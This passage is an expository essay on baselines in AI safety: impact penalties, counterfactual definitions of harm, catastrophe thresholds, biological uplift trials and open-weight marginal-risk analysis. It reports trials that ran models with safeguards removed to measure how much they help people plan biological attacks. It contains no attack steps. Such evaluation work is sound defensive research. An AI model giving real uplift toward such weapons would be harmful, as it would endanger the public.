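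The remaining candidate is a simple safe policy, such as keeping to the lane, leaving a gap and braking for obstacles. In the comments on Vika's post, Alexander Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it as the baseline instead of inaction. The baseline would then reflect what should normally happen, and the agent would try to improve on it. Lindner and his colleagues also consider a policy written by experts, but they warn that writing one takes a long time and isn't always feasible. They regard safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

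In the same discussion, Krakovna was wary of building in what should happen. Specifying that usually takes human input for each new environment, and impact penalties were an attempt to avoid that work. For a car, the work seems unavoidable, but it is at least less work than describing good driving in full, since the policy has to be safe but needn't be fast or polite. That makes a safe policy the most practical of the three baselines for a single well-understood task, though expectations probably better predict what people will call an impact.

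### When any movement changes everything

Comparing an agent with inaction can also make the agent too passive, even where doing nothing is harmless. Lindner and colleagues trace this to environments with nonlinear dynamics, in which a tiny difference can grow into a large one. For example, if a small difference in the weather doubles every day, it grows about a thousandfold in ten days.

When a delivery robot crosses town, it stirs the air, and the weather some weeks later is quite different from what it would have been if the robot had stayed put. In an example with invented numbers, the penalty counts this difference as a deviation of 1.00. A careful route earns a reward of 10 and disturbs nothing else. A short cut earns 11 but breaks a fence, which adds 0.05 to the deviation. The robot's total is its reward minus the deviation times the weight β.

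| Choice | Reward | Deviation | Total if β = 5 | Total if β = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful route | 10 | 1.00 | 5.00 | −15.00 |
| Short cut | 11 | 1.05 | 5.75 | −15.25 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The careful route scores higher than the short cut only if β is above 20, but the robot goes out at all only if β is below about 10.5. So no weight produces the careful delivery the designer wants. This is true whether the baseline is never having moved or omitting the latest step, provided the robot predicts consequences far enough ahead. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent begins to act. Lindner and his colleagues warn that the agent may then go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour, as this robot would.

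The problem gets worse as agents become better at prediction. A robot with a crude model would consider only the fence, not the weather. But designers can't solve the problem by keeping the model crude, because an agent needs an accurate model to foresee real side effects.

Lindner and his colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single histories, as Armstrong and Levinstein did in their formula for low impact. The weather in a month's time is about equally unpredictable whether or not the robot goes out, so this part of the deviation nearly cancels. If the careful route then has a deviation of 0 and the short cut 0.05, a weight of 25 gives the careful route 10 points and the short cut 9.75. In 2021 Lindner and his colleagues knew of no working method based on this idea. The designer would also still have to say which changes matter, since people would mind a robot causing a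 hurricane but not shifting next month's drizzle.

### Harm compared with a default action

The counterfactual account of harm, which compares how a person fares with how they would otherwise have fared, has the same difficulty with "doing nothing". A surgeon who walks out in the middle of an operation has done nothing from that moment on. Richens and colleagues therefore measure the shortfall from a named default action. If an agent takes action *a* in context *x* and the outcome is *y*, their full formula for the harm compared with the default action *ā* is

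$$h(a,x,y) = \int P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}\, dy^*$$

Here *U* is the person's utility and *y\** is an outcome that might have followed from the default. The probability takes account of what actually happened to this person, because that is evidence about how she would have fared otherwise. The benefit, *b*, has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Richens and his colleagues prove that

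$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \bar a] = \mathbb{E}[b] - \mathbb{E}[h]$$

Richens and his colleagues compare two treatments that each raise survival from 50% to 80%. The benefit minus the harm is 0.3 − 0 for the treatment that kills nobody and 0.4 − 0.1 for the one that kills some patients who would have lived without it. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. To make it prefer the first, Richens and his colleagues subtract a multiple of the harm, so that the agent maximises *U* − λ*h*. This term resembles an impact penalty but requires the person's utility function, which the inventors of impact penalties hoped to do without.

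An AI that is averse to harm can choose differently from one that is cautious in the ordinary sense of avoiding variance. Suppose an AI assistant manages Alice's $80 investment, which has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and refund the $80, or make a clever trade that adds exactly $10 to her return. An assistant averse to variance never makes the trade. It either enlarges the investment or cancels it, depending on how averse it is, because its objective penalizes market fluctuations in the same way as losses it causes itself. If the assistant is instead averse to harm, and the default is to leave the investment alone, it makes the trade whenever λ, the weight it gives to harm, is above about 12.

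### Objectives that ignore what would have happened

Variance is an example of what Richens and his colleagues call a factual objective, which scores what happened without comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. Standard machine-learning methods all use factual objectives. Their main theorem is that, for every factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which an agent that maximises the objective may choose a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another action offers the person at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Retraining the agent in the new conditions doesn't help. The theorem requires only that the person's utility depends on the outcome, and not just on the action, for the default action and at least two alternatives.

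For example, suppose a designer notices that treatment 2 kills some patients and takes off extra points for any death that follows it. The agent now prefers treatment 1, as it should. But in another population, treatment 1 might kill some patients while treatment 2 is harmless. Both would still have a survival rate of 80%, so the agent could not detect the change from the survival figures and would go on choosing treatment 1.

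The theorem proves that such a change exists, not that it is likely. An agent that maximises *U* − λ*h* avoids the problem only if it has a correct causal model of the new conditions. Outcome data alone can't supply one, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Richens and his colleagues also tried their method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The default was a dose of zero, and harm meant worse symptoms than the patient would have had without the drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ set to 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, harm rises steeply while the benefit hardly grows, so lowering the dose somewhat could halve the expected harm with a 0.2% loss of average benefit, or cut it by 90% with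 a 2% loss.

A variance-averse agent would also have chosen a lower dose in this model. Richens and his colleagues then changed the model so that outcomes for untreated patients varied widely and higher doses reduced the variation. The variance-averse agent now raised the dose above the most effective level, which gave patients less benefit and more harm.

The recommended reduction depends on the default of zero. If 19.3 mg were the standard treatment and therefore the default, that dose would cause no harm by this formula, because it would be compared with itself. It would still have the greatest average benefit, so no value of λ would make the agent lower it. A doctor who prescribed 17.3 mg would instead be harming every patient who would have done better on the higher dose. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a doctor who wants to know whether the drug makes people worse should compare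 it with no drug.

### Harm compared with a default utility

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern define the default by the person's condition instead of the agent's action. Their main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. The driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take control, but the collision is 8 seconds away. His car steers into the safety fence, which injures him less badly than the collision would have. Let his utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car.

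Compared with doing nothing, the car has benefited Bob by 0.5. Beckers and his colleagues reach a different verdict with two conditions for harm:

- The person's actual utility is below a default utility, *d*.
- The agent's action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

If Bob could expect to arrive unhurt, *d* is 1 and his 0.5 meets the first condition. The second condition uses a definition of causation that allows some actual facts to be held fixed while the action changes. The car did not hit the stationary vehicle. With that fact held fixed, Bob would have been unhurt if the car had not hit the fence, so steering into the fence harmed him.

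They call a harm strict only if the alternative would not have left the person worse off. If the car could only hit the fence or collide with the obstacle, the harm wasn't strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes that third option and Bob is right that he could have swerved, the harm is strict. Bob and the manufacturer can agree on *d* and still disagree about what else the car could have done.

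The two definitions also differ when one cause of death forestalls another. Suppose a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp whose inhabitants a rebel group was about to kill. The refugees would have died anyway, so a simple counterfactual comparison shows no harm. Beckers and his colleagues hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill them. On that assumption, the refugees would have survived without the bombing, so the drone harmed them. Richens and colleagues can reach the same answer by ignoring the drone's effect on what the rebels did, but the analyst has to choose which effects to ignore. Beckers and his colleagues object that this makes it too easy to get the answer one wants.

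A default utility also separates harming people from failing to help them. A waiter is worse off without a tip than with one. Beckers and his colleagues think that in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default should include the tip, so a customer who leaves none harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the customer who leaves none doesn't harm the waiter. They give no general method for choosing the default, and they regard disagreement about it as a feature of their definition of harm.

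Richens and his colleagues reply with a case in which the same default utility is used to judge two people's actions. Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, and she has no duty to give them. Unknown to her, Eve is planning to rob Bob and would have been scared off by a golf club. Eve clearly harms Bob, so the default utility must be higher than his utility after the robbery. But then Alice has harmed him too, since he would have been better off with the clubs. Using default actions instead avoids this result, because Alice and Eve can each be compared with a different default.

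Beckers and his colleagues give their own counterexample, in which a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor took the default action and so, by the formula, caused no harm. Richens and his colleagues reply that this only compares the medicine with itself, and that anyone asking whether it hurt the patient should compare it with no treatment. Their reply is sound, but it means that the formula doesn't determine which comparison to make. People who use these definitions replace "nothing" with a norm that somebody has to supply, whether they set a default action or a default utility.

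### A baseline for catastrophe

Impact penalties use a baseline to restrain an agent, while Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy use one to judge its performance in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Their baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, is the expected value of the future if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as before. An agent that scores above this value has done good, however much it has changed the world, while one that scores below it has done damage, though this may be as minor as a broken vase.

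To measure how bad the damage is, they add a second reference point, the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$. This is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, it is independent of the designer's reward function and has the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance *V* is η-catastrophic if

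$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

The authors explain the idea with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build cities out of blocks. If a program filled every cell of the game's world at random, everything the players had made would be gone, and the new world would almost certainly contain no buildings or parks. It would also be very unlikely to contain the things players hate most, so the orthogonal value is far better than what a malicious agent would aim for. The authors think this fits the usual worry about misaligned AI, that a system will destroy what people value while pursuing something else.

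Both values can be calculated for a world represented as a board of 48 by 48 squares. One square is the best state of the world and another is the worst, and the designer's reward depends on how near the world is to each. Past human effort has brought the world fairly close to the best square, and without an agent, people usually move it one step closer each turn. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a score of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

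About 4.1 of the 7.8 points come from the world's present condition, and the other 3.7 from the progress that people would go on to make. An agent that froze the world as it found it would therefore score 4.1, making its performance about 0.47-catastrophic. Yet it would have no impact when measured against a starting-state baseline.

This definition stays close to the inaction baseline, but it brings in a norm through the choice of η and through the designer's preferences, which determine the value of every outcome. It also assumes that the world would go reasonably well without the agent. If people were steadily making things worse, the baseline value could fall below the orthogonal value, and the formula would become meaningless. Marklund and his colleagues consider such cases contrived.

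They compare their baseline value with a proposal that Vanessa Kosoy made in 2021, in which an agent can choose at every step to let the human act instead. Her baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. Kosoy requires that an AI should not make things worse, by the user's own lights, than leaving the user to handle them alone. If υ is one of the worlds that the AI considers possible and $V_\upsilon$ is the value to the user at the moment when somebody measures the result, the requirement is

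$$\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon}\left[\max\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[V_\upsilon] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}[V_\upsilon]\}\right] \le \epsilon$$

where ε is a small allowance. As in the harm formula of Richens and his colleagues, only shortfalls count, so a gain in one possible world can't make up for a loss in another. But this formula averages over chance events within each world before it takes the shortfall. A treatment that saved 40 patients and killed 10 by chance would pass, although their formula would count the 10 deaths.

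An AI that always delegates meets the requirement trivially but is useless. Kosoy proposes that the AI instead choose among actions the user might plausibly have taken, favouring those after which the user reports better prospects of success. The AI might pick an action that distorts the user's judgement. If the user would take such an action 1% of the time, and the AI chooses at random from the best fifth of the user's likely actions, the risk rises to at most 5%. The AI must therefore improve the other cases enough to offset the added risk.

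On a motorway, the delegation baseline assumes a competent driver instead of a limp one. The person at the wheel provides the standard, so nobody has to define safe driving. But the baseline also assumes that this person can take over when the agent gives up control. Bob needed 10 seconds to do so and had 8. If he was wrong about his reactions, handing him control would have had the same result as doing nothing.

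## The control group in trials of biological uplift

Researchers who want to know how much an AI model helps people can observe how people work without it, whereas designers of impact penalties have to simulate a world without their agent. In an uplift trial, researchers recruit participants with a given level of skill, randomly assign some to use the model and the rest to a control group, and give everyone the same task. Graders then score the work, ideally without knowing which group it came from. The uplift is how much better the group with the model does than the control group.

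Random assignment means the groups differ in talent and motivation only by chance, so a difference in scores too large to be due to chance must come from the model. Much of this work concerns biology, because companies and governments fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Participants in these trials write plans, answer questions or practise laboratory techniques rather than make a weapon, so researchers have to judge what the scores imply about real attacks.

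### Plans on paper

The early public trials took place on paper. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) include among them a RAND exercise by Mouton, Lucas and Guest and an OpenAI study by Patwardhan and colleagues, both from 2024. OpenAI gave its control group only internet access, and most later trials have done the same. In *Frontier Red Team*, Anthropic says that AI's usefulness should be measured against the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet.

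Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders at the consulting firm Deloitte gave average scores of 25% to the control group, 42% to the group with Sonnet 4 and 63% to the group with Opus 4. Anthropic reports the uplift as 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

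Anthropic's threat analysis had produced two thresholds. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while an uplift of at least 5 times, or of 80 percentage points, would create significant additional risk. No model could have reached the upper threshold in this trial, because the control group scored 25%. Five times that score is 125%, and adding 80 points gives 105%. If every participant using a model had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been 4 times. Both versions of the upper threshold are out of reach whenever the control group scores more than 20%.

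Opus 4 stayed below the lower threshold, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to rule out a need for stricter safeguards. This was prudent because the ratio depends heavily on a control group of about ten people. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points on either side of that group's average. A score of 63% would be an uplift of 1.7 times if the average were 38%, and 5.3 times if it were 12%. The scores also measure the quality of a plan rather than its chance of success, and every participant made critical errors, with or without Claude.

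### Novices in a laboratory

A written plan doesn't show whether its author can carry it out. Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research group Active Site, therefore ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stand in for dual-use work. The control group of 76 could use the internet, while the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

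Five people in the control group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), a result compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by about three quarters. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also got further before failing and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

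The trial was inconclusive partly because the researchers had overestimated how often the control group would succeed. They chose the sample size expecting 18.8% of people with only the internet and 40.4% of people with AI to complete the core tasks. At the success rate they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial needs far more people when success is rare, and researchers can't know how rare it is until a control group has tried the tasks.

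The trial also shows why researchers should not rely only on asking people how much AI helps. Between weeks two and eight, the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

### Ratio or difference

Novices gained much more from AI when they worked at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had a technical background and could program, each worked either only with AI or only without it.

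Their headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so for a success rate $p_0$ in the control group and $p_1$ in the AI group there are three ways to state the same result:

$$\text{difference} = p_1 - p_0, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

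Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a gain of about 12 points and a ratio of about 3.5. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the success rates when successes are rare, but much larger when they are common. If the control group's accuracy had been 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant a rise to 81%, which is less than double.

| Trial and measure | Control | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
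|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, average mark for a plan (Opus 4) | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | 38 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, accuracy | about 5% | over 17% | about 3.5 | about 12 points |
| Hong and colleagues, core tasks completed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 points |
| Hong and colleagues, the task with the largest gain | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 13.5 points |

The gains in accuracy at the computer and in success at the best laboratory task are almost equal in percentage points, but relative to the control group, one ratio is nearly three times the other. A writer can likewise describe a rise from 5% to 10% as a doubling to alarm readers, or as five percentage points to reassure them.

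Estimates of harm depend on the difference in success rates. If a thousand people attempt something, a rise from 5% to 10% adds 50 successes, while a rise from 0.005% to 0.01% adds 0.05. But the difference measured in a trial can't simply be applied to real attackers, who have to find their own materials and equipment and so probably succeed much less often than the participants. The ratio is more likely to hold for them, though that is also an assumption. Anthropic says it isn't sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift.

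In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend the ratio of the success rate with AI to the success rate without it as the main measure, because it has no units and allows comparisons between tasks. If nobody in the control group succeeds and somebody with AI does, the ratio is infinite. They treat this as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. In a small trial, the warning would often be false. If people without AI succeed 5% of the time, a control group of ten has a 60% chance of having no successes. Publishing both success rates and the number of people in each group avoids this problem and lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

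### Experts, and an older model as the control

The measured benefit of AI also depends on the skill of the control group. On one of the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts with the internet alone scored 22.2%. AI multiplied the novices' score by more than five, but they scored only a quarter higher than the experts, who had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The first comparison is relevant to how much AI helps an amateur, and the second to whether an amateur with AI can replace a specialist.

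The result also depends on what materials the control group receives. On one set of problems, Zhang and his colleagues gave all participants the published paper behind the task, and the advantage of AI disappeared. The control group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534. The researchers suspect that much of the usual uplift on such a task comes from finding the right paper. However, they accidentally left out part of the instructions, which weakens the result.

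Vaccaro and her colleagues want every trial to include a third condition in which the AI works alone. In the trial by Zhang and his colleagues, the models alone often scored higher than novices who used them. This suggests the novices used the models badly, so an uplift trial can underestimate what a more practised user would achieve.

Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, included an older model as one of the comparisons. The participants were biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise, and each had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. Six had only the internet, ten had the older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained.

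Comparison with the internet-only group measures what AI adds in total, and comparison with the Opus 4.6 group measures what the new model adds to the old one. Protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those written with the internet alone. They had 4.3 critical failures on average, 2.3 fewer than the 6.6 with Opus 4.6. But in an earlier trial, biologists using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, and against that baseline the improvement is only 1.3. The lower average with Opus 4.5 may not mean it was more helpful than Opus 4.6. Its users had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, and with ten people in each group, a gap of this size could also be due to chance.

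A single critical failure ruins the whole procedure, so a protocol with four is as useless as one with seven. Anthropic's benchmark for a notable result was an average of fewer than 1.8 failures, a fixed standard that doesn't depend on a control group. In a second trial, ten biologists with Mythos Preview wrote plans for catastrophic scenarios, and expert graders judged the results consistent with those from earlier generations of models. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, so the comparison relies on the graders' judgement.

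Anthropic also says it measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much less capable. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), OpenAI's policy uses the tools of 2021. But no group in the Mythos Preview trial worked with the tools of 2023. Measuring uplift against that baseline therefore requires an estimate of how the internet-only group would have done three years earlier, which the trial can't provide.

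Anthropic's assessments now focus less on novices and more on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed them up. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, notes that the company already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. The reviewers urge Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants. Experts start from a higher score, so a model has less room to multiply it, but a small improvement in a capable team could matter more than a large one in a group that would fail anyway.

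### With or without safeguards

Anthropic removed the safeguards from its models, and Hong and his colleagues switched off the safety classifiers. Such trials measure what a model could do for an attacker who gets past its protections or steals it. If the protections work, the trials overstate what the released product does for an ordinary user. The weak result in the laboratory is more reassuring because it came from models without classifiers. The 2.53-times uplift for Opus 4 was measured without safeguards, so it is not an estimate of what the public version adds.

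Zhang and his colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6% of the participants with AI didn't mention any difficulty getting past them. The researchers conclude that safeguards hardly hinder this kind of use. They may be right, but the figure doesn't show how much more the participants would have achieved without safeguards. To measure that, a trial would have to give one group the model with safeguards and another group the model without them.

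### An internet without AI

Search engines now answer many questions with AI-written text, so a person with "the internet only" may use AI without meaning to. Hong and colleagues blocked AI companies' sites and the AI summaries in search results, on both the network and the participants' devices, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group later admitted to using AI tools occasionally. Zhang and colleagues had their control group search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary, but they couldn't rule out that some participants used AI elsewhere. Anthropic says only that its control group for Opus 4 had basic internet resources.

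The effect of such contamination is easy to calculate. Suppose a fraction *q* of the control group uses AI and does as well as the AI group. The control group's success rate is then $p_0 + q(p_1 - p_0)$, and the measured difference is

$$(1-q)(p_1 - p_0)$$

If the true success rates are 10% without AI and 30% with it, and a fifth of the control group uses AI, the measured difference shrinks from 20 points to 16, and the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.1. In the laboratory trial, that share was at most about 5% (four people), and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

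Carefully blocking AI has a drawback too, because almost nobody outside a trial uses an internet without it. A control group with AI blocked is right for measuring how much AI as a whole has added to people's abilities. A trial measuring what one more model adds should give the control group ordinary search, including its AI answers, and probably the free chatbots as well. Blocking also doesn't restore the internet of 2023, since it can't remove pages that people have written with AI's help. "Internet only" now describes several different baselines, so researchers should report which one they used.

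### Baseline attackers in risk models

The great strength of an uplift trial is that it isolates the effect of access to a model. Benchmarks had shown models outperforming specialists on questions about laboratory work, but a trial with a control group found that novices with those models did hardly better in the laboratory than novices without them. That result applies only to the people and models tested. The participants were mostly undergraduates, the newest models came out in August 2025, and Hong and his colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

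A trial also says nothing about how many people will attempt an attack or how much damage they would do. Quantitative risk models try to fill this gap. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the yearly risk from one type of attack by multiplying four factors:

$$R = N \times A \times P \times D$$

*N* is the number of attackers, *A* the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *D* the damage if it does. The modellers first estimate all four for a baseline threat actor, an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. They then estimate them again for an attacker with a model of a given ability. The increase in *R* is the marginal risk.

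*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, for which there are far more records than for biological attacks. The modelled attackers range from amateurs to the most capable states. In the baseline, attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest benchmark task in the study. The modellers estimate the baseline from crime statistics, case studies and the judgement of an expert reviewer. As a check, they once falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three.

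Like a control group, this baseline can be contaminated, because the statistics cover roughly the last two or three years, when some attackers already had chatbots. Murray and colleagues reply that the models of the time were too weak to matter much. In May 2024, GPT-4o could solve only 12.5% of the tasks in one of their two benchmarks.

To estimate the uplift, the modellers ask experts what value a factor would take if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. Nine people did this for one of the attacks, and language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates for the rest. Murray and colleagues prefer benchmarks to uplift trials as evidence because trials are expensive and soon out of date. However, with benchmarks someone has to judge how a test score translates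 into a successful attack, whereas in a trial researchers observe at least part of that step. In seven of the nine cases, the models available at the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline.

Large errors in the baseline are easy to make because the four factors multiply. If each is too high by 78%, their product is ten times too high. The effect of such an error depends on how the modeller adds the uplift. Suppose that attacks cause $10 million of damage a year without AI and $20 million with it, so AI adds $10 million. A modeller who puts the baseline at $1 million, and correctly believes that AI doubles the damage, will conclude that AI adds $1 million, a tenth of the true figure. Another who starts from the same baseline, but separately estimates the damage with AI at $20 million, will conclude that AI adds $19 million, almost twice the true figure.

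*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under its other assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion a year. All the paper's dollar results are proportional to the baseline, so the added cost is about $14 billion at the low end of the interval and $136 billion at the high end.

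An error of this size doesn't change the paper's conclusion about public access, because even the lowest estimate is far above its $1 billion reference point for catastrophic harm. The conclusion about restricted access depends more on the baseline. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 7% of the public level if the low baseline is right, and to about 0.7% if the high one is. The calculation also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. If AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from the most common attacks, such as phishing, the central estimate would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

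For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to set any numerical threshold. A large part of the difficulty is that the baseline risk is uncertain. Murray and his colleagues note that the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk, but the limit is loose. If the yearly chance of some kind of attack is 1%, the chance of thirty years without one is 74%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, it is 97%. Thirty years without an attack therefore barely distinguish the two rates, yet a model that doubled the risk would add about one attack a century at the higher rate and one every thousand years at the lower.

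## Open-weight models and a baseline that moves

Nobody can say whether the yearly risk of a biological attack is nearer 1% or 0.1%, but a company about to release a model can still ask how much the model would add to what attackers already have. That question came to dominate the debate over open-weight models, largely because a company can't withdraw such a model after releasing it.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run it. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch how customers use the model, block people who misuse it and tighten the safeguards later. A company that publishes the weights for download gives up all of this. It can ask websites to stop hosting the files, but people who already have copies can keep them and retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

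An open-weight release can't be undone, so the developer has to judge the risk beforehand. But earlier releases can't be undone either, which weakens the case against each new one. If thousands of people already have a similar model, withholding the new one doesn't take the old one away. Each open release therefore permanently changes the baseline for the next.

### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this comparison into a procedure. To assess the marginal risk of open models against earlier technology, closed models or some other baseline, the analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and answers six questions about it. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples using the evidence available in early 2024.

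| Question | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of people who did not consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the threat, and who is behind it? | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to attack | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. What is the risk without open models? | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist, and one chat bot produced over 100,000 images |
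| 3. What defences exist already? | Defenders run the same tools first and pay people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software runs on ordinary computers |
| 4. What do open models add? | No known case of successful malicious use | Non-experts can make images of a specific person, and real victims have suffered |
| 5. How easily can people defend against the addition? | The models also help defenders find and repair flaws | Stopping the spread of general image models is not feasible, though a crackdown on specially tailored ones is |
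| 6. What is uncertain or assumed? | Defenders keep better access to tools, and the balance with attackers does not shift dramatically | People will go on misusing models already released, whatever safeguards later ones have |

They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a considerable amount in the second.

The second and third questions set the baseline. The baseline includes defences as well as dangers, so a model that writes phishing emails adds little risk if existing filters would stop them. The analyst can also choose a hypothetical baseline, such as the same model offered only through the company's service. Safeguards on such services sometimes fail, so Kapoor and his colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

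They then applied the six questions to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. By their scoring, four of the seven gave no evidence of marginal risk. The study of biological weapons left out four of the six questions, including the one about existing risk. Kapoor and his colleagues think the dispute had been so bitter because researchers were analysing different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

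They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed. On its own, though, it can't show whether open models increase the risk, so what a government should conclude from the gap depends on who has to prove their case.

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a report on open models in response to an executive order. The agency also weighed marginal risks and benefits. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks so that it could act later if necessary. Later arguments about the marginal risk of AI models largely start from these two documents.

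Kapoor and his colleagues say their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It has no method for weighing the risks against the benefits, it leaves out the downsides of not releasing, and it covers only dangers people have already thought of. Its conclusions also go out of date. By 2026, Project Glasswing, Anthropic's search for software flaws, had found 10,000 critical ones in a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Defenders had the model first in that case, as the 2024 analysis assumed they would, but anyone repeating the analysis today would have to answer the fourth question again.

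### When nobody can measure the total

The strongest reason for comparing is that people often have to decide without being able to measure the total risk. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a paper from the Australian research agency CSIRO, consider organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. They give four reasons why nobody may know how often either one gets the right answer:

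- The answer is unknowable. A court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns what he would have done on bail.
- It comes too late, as when a supplier's fraud appears years after its approval.
- It costs too much. Three experts could judge a research paper reliably in five hours each, but not every paper submitted.
- Somebody withholds it, for example because an organisation doesn't want to track how accurate its own reviewers are.

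Their example is an organisation in which two people score each application, and a third steps in if the scores are too far apart. The organisation wants to replace one of the reviewers with a language model. It has no record of which past applications deserved to succeed, so it can't calculate an error rate for either arrangement. It can still check whether the model gives the same score when someone rewords an application, and how often it agrees with the human reviewers. Chen and her colleagues would rank one system above another only if it does no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one.

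Chen and her colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the old arrangement's risk is tolerable. They also concede that people usually accept such arrangements because nothing has gone badly wrong or because they have no better alternative. Consistency is also an imperfect substitute for accuracy, since a model could be very consistent by always favouring long applications.

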